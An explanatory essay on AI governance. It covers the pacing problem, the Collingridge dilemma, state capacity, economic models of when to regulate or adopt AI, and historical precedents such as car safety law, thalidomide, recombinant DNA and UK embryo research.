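# Regulatory speed and state capacity relative to the pace of AI deployment

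## The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma and state capacity

Companies develop and release artificial intelligence (AI) systems quickly, and some uses may be hard to reverse once many people rely on them. Whether governments can set and enforce rules in time has therefore become a central question about AI. Optimists expect governments to act on powerful systems before serious harm occurs, while pessimists, some of whom think delay is unavoidable, expect laws and agencies to arrive too late. The debate draws on two ideas from the study of technology, the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma, and on a concept from political science, state capacity.

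Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people were using the chatbot in education, law and healthcare. Italy banned it temporarily over privacy concerns, and the European Union sped up negotiations on the AI Act, its general law on AI, to cover the models underneath such products. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) use the episode in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* to illustrate that policy almost always comes after the fact. Italy's regulator did act only after the product was released, but it acted quickly.

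### Relative speed

The pacing problem is the claim that a technology changes faster than the laws and agencies meant to govern it. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in Adam Thierer, The Bridge, 2018). Exponential change means doubling at regular intervals. Legal change has no such unit, so the comparison is hard to take literally, but a simple calculation captures most of it. Suppose a government needs L years to produce a rule and enforce it, and some measure of the technology doubles every d years. By the time the government enforces the rule, the measure has grown by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a three-year delay and a one-year doubling time, the factor is 8. If the doubling time is six months, the factor is 64, even though the government is no slower.

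The calculation also shows a weakness in Downes's contrast. If the delay and the doubling time both stay constant, every rule arrives when the technology has reached eight times the level that prompted it. The gap therefore grows in absolute terms but stays proportionally the same. It would widen proportionally only if technology accelerated beyond steady doubling or law slowed down.

Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) make both charges in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In his own chapter, Marchant gives evidence that US legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react in recent decades. One of his examples has more to do with drafting than slowness, and a faster Congress could have made the same mistake. Congress tied clean-air deadlines to a particular ozone standard in the same statute that required the Environmental Protection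 Agency to update that standard periodically, so any update would make literal enforcement of the deadlines absurd.

Thierer, a critic of heavy regulation, traces the problem to three causes: cheap digital components that inventors can combine in new ways, a public that quickly comes to expect new products, and an American government slowed by accumulated old rules. Only the components are largely outside a government's control. The burden of old rules varies by country and over time, and reform could reduce it. Thierer also notes that many advocates of innovation see a "pacing benefit", since slow regulators leave inventors alone. Some legal scholars reject the premise that law needs to catch up at all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes a contrarian view of calls to "future proof" the legal system.

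### Knowledge and control

David Collingridge described a different difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

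Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car. As Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered the design and use of cars in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution from mass motoring or the trouble with leaded petrol. Chesterman notes in *When to Regulate AI* that a British Royal Commission studied the risks of the car in 1906, before cars were common, and thought the chief one was the dust they threw up. Faster legislation at that time would have dealt with dust and not with carbon dioxide, although transport now produces about a quarter of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions.

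Thierer nonetheless argues, in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), that the dilemma more or less restates the pacing problem, with more stress on social causes and an implied remedy of early, precautionary control. The two overlap in that both end with a government acting late, but they differ in why it is late. Let K be the date on which people know enough about a harm to choose a remedy, E the date on which changing the technology becomes very costly, and L again the government's delay, here counted from K. A government that waits for adequate knowledge acts in time only if K + L comes before E. The pacing problem is that L is too long for the interval between K and E. The Collingridge dilemma, in its strict form, is that K does not come before E, so cutting L to zero would solve the pacing problem but not the dilemma.

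Conversely, a government may know exactly what to do and still take too long. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that many new technologies do harm through familiar mechanisms, such as pollutants from combustion, whose effects scientists can predict. Regulation of these technologies often lagged; countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. But it did catch up, and the article treats the claim that control is impossible as refuted by experience. It counts catching up as success, however, only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. The article also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the kinds of technology that have proved hardest to manage. That phrase fits general-purpose AI models well, since they can do many kinds of task and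 companies can build them into many products.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He recommended instead choosing technologies and policies that can be corrected cheaply when they turn out to be wrong, a property he called corrigibility. In the notation above, this pushes E later. Genus and Stirling list related advice from his work, including keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that someone who cannot predict anything about future errors cannot tell how much to spend on it. Croy also doubts that ignorance is usually so complete. For example, the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma less severe. K is better understood as a period over which knowledge accumulates, and a government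 can take cheap, reversible steps early in that period and expensive ones later. Waiting may also have value, because a later decision can use better information.

### State capacity and political will

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, and it depends on people, money, information and legal power. It helps explain why one government enforces a rule that another only announces, which the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma do not explain. *State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2016) defines it more exactly as the strength of the causal link between a policy and the outcome the government intends. Revenue, skilled officials and up-to-date information strengthen that link.

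They propose multiplying measures of these resources, because a state cannot make up for a lack of one by having more of another. Take a regulator that scores 0.9 out of 1 for money, 0.9 for staff and 0.1 for information. The average is 0.63, but the product is 0.08. A well-funded agency full of good engineers would be in roughly this position if it could not find out what a developer's newest model does.

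Lindvall and Teorell also conclude that researchers cannot observe capacity directly, only the resources that go into it. Budgets and staff numbers are therefore indirect evidence of what an agency could accomplish. Agencies also need time to build up skilled staff, so emergency funding from a parliament does not produce expertise the same year. Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter?* stresses that capacity matters in richer countries too, and describes recent policy thinking as shifting towards the ability to adopt policies, implement them and correct course.

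State capacity is separate from political will, which *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) says exists when enough decision makers intend to support an initiative and have committed themselves to it. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, warn that researchers who judge capacity by a state's effects on society may mistake a decision not to use power for an inability to use it. A parliament may vote down an AI bill that the state could have enforced, and an agency may miss a deadline for lack of staff even though its government cares about the work.

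In practice, a lack of political will is hard to distinguish from a lack of capacity. Transparency International's *The drivers of political will* observes that what outsiders see as a lack of will may be a symptom of weak capacity, since politicians hesitate to back a reform they expect to fail. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because hiring engineers does little if a government has decided not to regulate an industry.

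### Two clocks

Judging whether a government acts in time means comparing two sequences of events. The AI sequence starts when a model acquires a capability, even if nobody outside the company knows. The developer usually deploys the model internally first, using it in its own work, including tests and research, and then releases it to customers or the public. Wide use follows, and finally lock-in, when so many people and organisations rely on the technology that changing it is very costly. Lock-in is partly technical because, as Croy explains, altering one entrenched technology means altering others that depend on it. It is also political because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes, groups with an interest in a technology's survival grow up around it and obstruct control.

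The government clock starts with notice, when officials learn of the capability or harm. It runs through the decision to act, the adoption of a rule and the application date, when a legal duty begins to apply, often well after the law enters into force. It ends with enforcement. Regulatory delay is the time from the appearance of a capability or harm to the enforcement of a rule against it, including any period before officials knew about it.

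The timelines for AI and its regulation need not start together, and neither has to include every stage. Italy could act quickly against ChatGPT because it already had a privacy law and an authority to apply it. A government that waits for a product launch, however, starts only after the capability has been developed and deployed internally. In the introduction to Marchant and colleagues' volume, Andrew Askland considers leaving a technology mostly alone until it nears the market, but objects that regulators would then have to learn about it in a hurry, when its design may already be hard to change.

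How early a rule must take effect depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A rule against biased scoring in a hiring tool may still achieve most of its purpose if it arrives after the tool's release. If the danger is that anyone could download a model and modify it, the rule must apply before release, because release cannot be reversed. If a model could cause damage during the developer's own tests, a rule that first applies at release is too late.

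### What acting in time requires

The claim that governments will act in time amounts to five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The state sees the problem.
2. It has a legal power that covers the problem.
3. It decides to use that power.
4. It has the means to carry the decision out.
5. It finishes before the step that is costly to undo.

Suppose each of the five conditions has an independent 80% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a government can look fairly reliable at every stage and still fail more often than it succeeds. If each condition has a 90% chance, the overall chance rises to 59%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, each condition needs about an 87% chance of holding.

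These percentages are illustrative, and the assumption that the conditions are independent is wrong. Some conditions tend to be met together, which raises the joint chance. An agency with expert staff is more likely both to notice a danger and to be able to respond to it, and politicians are readier to use a power when they trust the agency that holds it. If the same states always passed or failed every test together, the joint chance would be 80%. Other conditions tend to conflict, which lowers it. Conclusive evidence of harm tends to arrive late, when a technology is already in wide use, so a state often sees the problem most clearly when it has least time left to act. This is the Collingridge dilemma, expressed as a negative correlation between the first and fifth conditions. In the worst case, where each failure occurs on a different occasion, five conditions at 80% give a joint chance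 of zero. Without knowing how the conditions are correlated, we can say only that the joint chance is between 0 and 80%.

The sum also covers only one attempt by one government, but several governments may try, and one that fails may try again. Three independent attempts at 33% would give about a 70% chance of at least one success. However, a success in one country may not protect people in another, and a second attempt starts when AI is further along.

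The opposite claim, that governments can never keep up, also depends on assumptions. One is that regulatory delay is fixed, but in the earlier calculation, a government that halves its delay whenever the doubling time halves falls no further behind in proportion. Another is that every new product requires a new rule, when a broadly worded law may already cover it. The claim also tends to rest on hard technological determinism, the view that technology develops independently of the state. Even Thierer, who thinks the pacing problem is real, rejects that view and notes that technology can strengthen governments as well as their opponents. A state that can make developers wait for a safety test before release can slow AI deployment itself. Finally, the claim assumes that a late rule is worth nothing, which is plainly false for harms that stop when the rule takes effect, though it may be true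 for harms that cannot be undone.

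## What formal models say about acting early or waiting

Since the 1970s, economists have studied the choice between acting now and waiting, mostly with forests and pollution as examples. Their central concept is option value, the gain from deciding later with better information. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, one of the choices is hard to undo, and waiting brings new information.

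### Option value

The idea entered economics through Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a planned ring road around Paris. Building it would permanently destroy old public forests, while waiting would leave the government free to build it later.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains the logic of waiting with a forest that a government can keep or convert to farmland. Suppose, for illustration, that farming yields 50 in each of two periods. Keeping the forest yields 20 in the first period and, with equal chances, either 120 or nothing in the second, depending on how valuable its species turn out to be. Immediate conversion is worth 100 and permanent preservation an expected 80, so an analyst who compares only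 these two will choose conversion. But a government that waits collects 20, learns what the forest is worth, and then either keeps it for 120 or converts it for 50. Waiting is therefore worth 20 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 50 = 105, and the 5 it adds over immediate conversion is the gain from keeping the choice open. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose irreversible projects too often, even when they are indifferent to risk.

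Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something by it and can still act on that information. A government that learns of a danger after losing the ability to respond gains nothing from having waited.

Arrow and Fisher treated the harmful activity as the irreversible step, so uncertainty was a reason to restrict it somewhat. The same mathematics can favour delaying the restriction if the restriction is also hard to undo. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, combines the two effects. The costs that rules impose on society and that it cannot recover favour waiting, while lasting damage favours acting early.

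In Pindyck's simplest model, the social cost of each unit of pollution fluctuates at random, and the government can pay a one-off, unrecoverable cost to end emissions. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a threshold for the social cost at which the government should do so. Uncertainty multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ depends on the discount rate and on how much the social cost fluctuates. With a discount rate of 4%, a volatility of 20% a year and no trend, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the social cost is double the ordinary threshold. This is a strong argument for waiting, but the model assumes that the social cost changes gradually and that emissions stop as soon as the government decides to stop them, and neither assumption is safe for AI.

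Research on climate and environmental policy has not settled whether the irreversibility of policy or of environmental damage matters more. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that the sunk costs and political inflexibility of policy often have the larger effect. In a stylised climate model in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of fast tipping points favour early action.

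### Two models of AI adoption

The best-known applications to AI concern how fast society should adopt the technology, rather than when parliaments should legislate. Delay in these models means slower adoption, which in practice usually requires early regulation.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is mild evidence against it. The key assumption is that this evidence accumulates at the same rate regardless of how many sectors have adopted the new technology.

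Let μ be the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ the rate at which it would arrive, and η the chance that a sector using the technology cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds μλη times the lasting loss from being stuck with it. As μ falls, more sectors meet this condition, starting with those where the potential damage is smallest. Adoption should therefore be gradual, and it typically accelerates once a disaster looks unlikely.

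In the paper's numerical example, μ, the probability that the technology will cause a disaster, starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. One year without a disaster lowers μ only to 19.2%, and 20 years lower it to 8.4%. The six-month pause in training powerful models that an open letter demanded in 2023 would lower it to 19.6%, unless researchers learned faster during the pause. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

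In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the damage grows with capability and, in sectors that cannot switch back, never ends. At the model's 4% discount rate, permanent damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is 500. The benefits also grow faster, but a short delay gives up little of them. The result depends heavily on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, and the model breaks down if the growth rate is higher. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

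Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax tailored to each sector could correct this. A cruder policy would bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and allow it in the others, which is still better than doing nothing. They add that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation can prevent misuse, so a government that is good at policing AI can let it spread sooner.

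Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. In this model, a planner chooses how much AI the economy adopts in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so a planner who permits no AI in that period learns nothing about it.

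Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, AI does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and the planner gives the second period a weight of 0.9. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm, again μ, is below 25%. If the planner can withdraw AI after discovering the harm, full adoption is worth 1 − 4μ + 0.9(1 − μ), which is positive when μ is below about 39%. When μ is between 25% and 39%, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe.

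If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to be more careful. With the same numbers, immediate full adoption is best only when μ is below about 15%. When μ is 20%, the best first-period adoption rate is about 69% of the economy. At 26%, the best rate is about 47%, though a planner unable to learn would adopt nothing. Compared with that planner, one who learns from use therefore adopts less when optimistic and more when mildly pessimistic. Gans calls the alternative, in which evidence arrives without adoption, "lab learning". Under that assumption, the prospect of learning can only delay irreversible adoption.

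Which assumption fits better depends on the harm. Developers and governments can test in a laboratory whether a model helps people write malicious software, but not how schools will adapt to chatbots over ten years. Gans stresses that laboratory studies miss such wider adjustments.

Gans's reversible case also assumes, generously, that the state withdraws AI as soon as it finds the harm. If the state fails half the time, the 39% threshold falls to about 30%. If it always fails, the threshold returns to 25%, and learning adds nothing to the case for full adoption. Adopting a product that is technically easy to withdraw is thus irreversible in practice if the government cannot get it withdrawn. Gans therefore regards investment in faster policy responses as a form of insurance.

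Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning both from use and from the passage of time. A firm in their model can raise the level of a technology but never lower it. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and may care less about harm to others. They prove that the best policy, judged by its worst case, is a cap on how far the technology can advance in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Of the policies that are best by this standard, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The policy is attractive for a regulator who knows less than the companies, but it requires a great deal of state capacity, because the regulator must measure the level of the technology, hold every developer to the cap and revise it on time.

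Knowledge gained early may also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares earlier and later pauses for safety research. An earlier pause protects more of the development that follows. A later pause is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and the knowledge from an earlier pause would have lost its value by then.

### The argument for waiting to regulate

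Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses option value to argue against early AI laws. In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold something similar, since they can keep their authority in reserve until they know where problems arise. On this view, the best response to a widening gap between technology and law "is often to wait". In these terms, the California governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, was a decision to keep the option open.

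Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. More than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents already bear on it, along with consumer protection, product recalls and case law on discrimination. *Regulatory real options*, a longer version of the argument from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, stresses that governments seldom reverse a regulation, citing a Deloitte estimate that 67.4% of US regulations have never been updated. It also concedes that the expected value of a rule may exceed the value of waiting.

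The chance to decide later is not always valuable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies should adopt AI, repeats a caution from the management literature that a real option requires a credible right to act, a limited downside and a meaningful later decision. Governments have the right to legislate, but it becomes less credible as an industry gains users and political allies. A limited downside is more doubtful, because someone who buys an option on a share can lose only its price, while a public that waits for a rule bears whatever harm occurs in the meantime. The OECD makes the same point about global warming, where damage may accumulate while governments gather evidence.

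Rinehart replies that, for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". Detection helps only if someone can still intervene, which is Fisher's second condition. The argument is much weaker for harms that spread quickly or cannot be undone than for fraud or discrimination, where courts and agencies can apply existing law and compensate at least some victims.

The Deloitte figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, since some rules go unchanged because they still work. To the extent that it does reflect inertia, it also counts against waiting, because a government too slow to correct a bad rule will probably be slow to adopt a good one once the evidence is available.

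### A worked example

Suppose that a harm is real with a probability of 20% and would cost 100. A rule against it costs 10 and, if adopted now, would prevent the harm completely. Acting now therefore costs 10. A government that waits for proof pays for the rule only if the harm is real, but the rule may come too late. Let q be the chance that the late rule misses the harm. The expected cost of waiting is

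0.2 × (10 + 100q) = 2 + 20q.

Waiting is better than acting early only if q, the probability that the government acts too late, is below 40%. Compared with acting early, waiting leaves a government that always acts in time 8 units better off and one that is always late 12 units worse off.

If the early rule is only half effective because its drafters misunderstand the problem, the expected loss from acting now is 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20. Waiting is then better whenever q is below 90%. This is the strongest case for delay, and it does not depend on AI being harmless.

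The 40% threshold limits how slowly a government can act, relative to the speed of the harm, if waiting for proof is to be worthwhile. As in the earlier discussion of the Collingridge dilemma, let L be the government's delay after it knows enough to choose a remedy. Suppose the harm becomes irreversible T years after that point on average, with an equal risk in each year. The government then acts too late with probability 1 − e^(−L/T), which is below 40% only if L is less than about half of T. A government that needs three years to act should therefore wait for proof only if it expects the harm to take about six years or more to become irreversible. If the early rule would be only half effective, a three-year delay still justifies waiting as long as T exceeds about 1.3 years.

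A government can also spend money to become faster. If q is 60%, waiting costs 14, which is worse than acting now. Suppose that spending 1 on monitoring, staff and draft powers would reduce q to 20%. Waiting would then cost 7 including the preparation, less than either waiting unprepared or acting now. Comparing only a law now with nothing now leaves out this option, which may be the best one. It resembles the company pilots in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, which let companies learn without committing fully.

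### When the early rule locks in

So far the early rule has cost only 10, but critics of early regulation object that a mistaken rule can itself become entrenched. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that businesses reorganise around a statute and that compliance work creates groups with an interest in keeping it. They cite a Californian flammability rule for furniture that in effect became a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants.

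Nuclear power is a larger example. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) reports that researchers in the 1950s were working on dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and light water reactors came to dominate even though experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design. Gans, citing earlier work by Bryan, attributes the path of nuclear power to choices made on military criteria, so regulation was not the only cause.

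Adding this cost to the worked example shows that legal lock-in can matter as much as technological lock-in. Suppose that, if the harm proves imaginary, the rule stays in force and costs a further 10. Acting now then costs 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18, and waiting is better if q is below 80%. If the further cost exceeds 15, waiting is better even if the late rule never works.

Supporters of early rules can answer that legislatures can repeal laws or include a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. A 50% chance of timely repeal would halve the expected further cost in the example and lower the threshold from 80% to 60%. Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses if legislators insist on acting, but doubt that politicians will carry out the reviews these require. CGO notes that Congress repeatedly extended parts of the USA Patriot Act that were due to expire in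 2005. Those extensions may reflect inertia or continued support, so they do not prove that sunset clauses fail. The nuclear case suggests that even when a rule does expire, its effects will persist if companies have already abandoned the alternatives.

Obidzinski and Deffains (2006), in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, find that waiting is worth more when the rule is more precise. A broad duty to take reasonable care loses less of its value when the technology changes than a detailed technical threshold does, so there is less reason to delay it. *The value of waiting in lawmaking* (2004) extends its basic model to include the possibility that an early law may produce information. For instance, a duty to report accidents would cost little, and the government would learn from the reports whether it needed to do more.

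### The missing probabilities

The formulas show which assumptions matter, but they cannot be used to work out the true probabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10%, and doubled it to 20% to cover lesser disasters as well. Their figure is therefore an informed opinion rather than a measured frequency. They also acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values that determine the best speed of adoption.

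The worked example is just as sensitive. The table below keeps the cost of the rule at 10 and again assumes that an early rule works fully and does not lock in. Each entry is the value of q below which waiting is better.

| Probability that the harm is real | If the harm costs 100 | If the harm costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Waiting always wins | 19% |
| 20% | 40% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

Two people who agree on the model and on the speed of government can thus reach opposite conclusions if one expects a harm of 100 and the other a harm of 1,000. The OECD reports a similar pattern in a study of Costa Rican forests. Uncertainty justified more conservation, but option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

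Waiting may not settle such disagreements either, because it helps only if the missing evidence arrives. The delay L is easier to estimate than the probability of a disaster, because governments have dated records of when they noticed earlier technologies, passed laws on them and began enforcing those laws.

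## What earlier technologies show about the delay of law

American laws on cars and medicines came after serious harm, but scientists and governments set rules for genetic engineering and embryo research while the dangers were still largely hypothetical.

### Cars and thalidomide

Americans were driving cars in large numbers by the 1920s, but Congress did not regulate how manufacturers built them until 1966. Before then, safety campaigns focused on roads and drivers. In *A Moment in Time*, a history for the Federal Highway Administration, Weingroff (2021) explains that the federal government was unwilling to tell private companies what to do and that carmakers believed safety did not sell. Ford had marketed a car with many safety features in 1956, and it sold badly.

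Ways to make cars safer were known years before the law was passed, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. In April 1959 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an assistant secretary of labor, wrote that the means of making cars safer were well known. The same month a lawyer named Ralph Nader published a similar argument, citing nearly 40,000 deaths a year. The law came seven years later. At that rate, well over a quarter of a million people died on American roads in the meantime, though safer cars would have saved only some of them.

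Once Congress took up the issue, it moved quickly. A Senate subcommittee began hearings in March 1965 and questioned 46 witnesses over the following year, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. The press then revealed that General Motors had paid private detectives to look for damaging information about him, and the company's president apologised at a televised hearing. The vehicle safety bill passed the Senate 76 to 0 and the House 317 to 0. President Johnson signed it in September 1966, less than 18 months after the first hearing, and federal standards began with the 1968 models, as Daugherty notes. Most of the delay thus came from a lack of political will, which persisted through decades of road deaths until the scandal.

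The US government already had part of the power it needed to deal with thalidomide. A German company patented this sedative in 1954, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Its American licensee applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval in September 1960. The law required companies to provide evidence that a drug was safe before they sold it. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts that Kelsey, one of the agency's few medical officers, found the evidence inadequate and refused approval despite constant pressure from the company. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports 17 cases in the United States and more than 2,500 in Germany.

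Because the company had to show that thalidomide was safe, Kelsey could keep it off the market on doubt alone, without knowing that it caused birth defects. Pre-market approval can therefore work before a government knows enough about a specific harm to choose a remedy for it, which eases the Collingridge dilemma. But the approval requirement covered only sales, and about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in an unregulated clinical trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

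Congress strengthened the law in 1962, and the FDA credits the near disaster with helping to pass a bill that was already pending. The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* describes the best-known change, which required companies to show that a drug is effective as well as safe. That requirement had little to do with birth defects, so the crisis seems to have affected the law's timing more than its contents. Kelsey's power came from a 1938 law that also followed a drug disaster and was already in place when she reviewed thalidomide.

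### Genetic engineering and embryo research

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists assemble from different organisms. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* traces the first warning to the biologist Robert Pollack, who objected to his colleague Paul Berg's work with genes from a tumour virus before its publication in 1972. Pollack feared that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg agreed to hold off.

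By the summer of 1973, other researchers had put engineered DNA into *E. coli*, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. In July 1974 Berg and colleagues published a letter calling for a moratorium, and scientists everywhere observed it. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and concluded, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued the guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of containment, ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and protective clothing.

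The NIH guidelines came three years after the first experiments, which is longer than Congress took to legislate on car safety once its hearings had begun. Scientists had paused the experiments that worried them while they worked out the rules, so the guidelines still came in time. The pause was possible because the people who noticed the danger were doing the research themselves, and because NIH funded the vast majority of it and could withdraw the money. Federal, state and local legislators proposed laws, but none passed. NIH could not have used its funding to restrain a company that paid for its own experiments, but commercial interest was only beginning. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974.

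Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The absence of an accident is therefore weak evidence that the guidelines prevented one. The case is better evidence that caution can have fairly small downsides when a rule is easy to relax, since the guidelines included a procedure for amending them. *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises the habit of treating Asilomar as a model and calls the conference as it is now remembered a "mythic construct".

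Britain took longer over embryo research. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was largely unregulated there when the first IVF baby was born in 1978, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. A government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock began work in 1982, and in 1984 it recommended a statutory licensing body and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament did not pass the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act until 1990. In the meantime, medical bodies ran a voluntary authority that inspected clinics and issued licences.

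The Act came late for IVF, which had produced about 1,000 babies worldwide by the mid-1980s, but early for embryo research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that until recently scientists could not keep embryos alive in the laboratory for 14 days, so the Act's limit preceded the capability by decades. This supports Fairfield's claim in *Runaway Technology* that law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it.

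If Britain had passed a law on embryo research sooner, it might have banned the research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill from Enoch Powell, a member of Parliament, that would have done so. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*, a report of a talk by the fertility specialist Peter Braude, describes how the bill's opponents made long speeches until it ran out of time. Five years later Parliament permitted the research under licence. Whether the delay was good or bad depends on one's view of the research. Supporters can see it as time to gather evidence and persuade the public, while those who consider the research wrong can see it as five more years of harm.

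### Four legal problems

Talk of law losing a race with technology treats each as a single thing whose progress can be measured. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects that writers on the subject have not justified this. Many inventions need no legal response at all; the electric can opener did not require any change to the law. Inventions that allow new kinds of conduct can cause four separate problems:

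- A new activity may need a special law to ban, restrict or encourage it, as embryo research did.
- It may be unclear how existing law applies. Judges in Illinois had to decide whether railway lines were private property or public highways, which affected who was liable for injured animals.
- Existing rules may cover too much or too little. An old rule of evidence excluded computerised business records because the computer did not preserve the original entry.
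- A rule may become obsolete. In 1992 Congress passed a law to compensate copyright owners for copying on digital tape, but most digital copying soon moved to the internet, which the law did not cover.

Only some of these problems need a new statute. Many courts, for example, changed the rule on computer records themselves. Bennett Moses also argues that careful drafting cannot prevent all four problems, because lawmakers cannot foresee every invention. A law requiring anti-lock brakes excludes other brakes that work equally well. A law on stopping distances is fairer, but it would still exclude a car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off anything it hit. A general duty to preserve life would cover every future car, but would give manufacturers little guidance. She therefore looks to agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep adapting the law.

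Dickinson goes further, arguing that the general tools of the common law, which judges develop case by case, already suit new technologies better than brittle special statutes. Bennett Moses's railway history is a counterexample. In 1842 an American court held that railway workers accepted the risk of injury. Better brakes and automatic couplers later gave the companies more control over safety, but the old rule left them little incentive to install them. Of 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287, or about 17%, had train brakes. Congress made safety equipment compulsory in 1893. Cars also needed a statute, passed in 1966, even though people were already suing General Motors over the design of its Corvair.

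Given this criticism, the pacing problem is partly a matter of workload. Suppose a technology raises ten new legal questions a year, and courts and agencies settle ten a year, taking three years over each. About 30 questions are then open at any time, but the number does not grow. If the technology begins to raise 20 questions a year, the backlog grows by ten a year even though the institutions work as fast as before. Whether the backlog grows therefore depends on how many questions institutions can settle each year relative to how many arise, not on how long each one takes. The original claim remains strongest where only a law written for the technology will do. British courts, for example, could not have created a national licensing system for embryo research.

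### Law's part in shaping technology

The race metaphor also implies that technology comes first and law reacts. Sheila Jasanoff argues in *Law, Science, and Technology* that law influences what counts as proof, who owns an invention, which risks are acceptable and the conditions in which scientists make discoveries. *Constitutional Moments in Governing Science and Technology* (Jasanoff, 2011) describes two broad cycles in American law. The first expanded state action and public participation, and the second reduced the state's role and encouraged universities and industry to commercialise research. If this is right, law helps determine how fast a technology develops.

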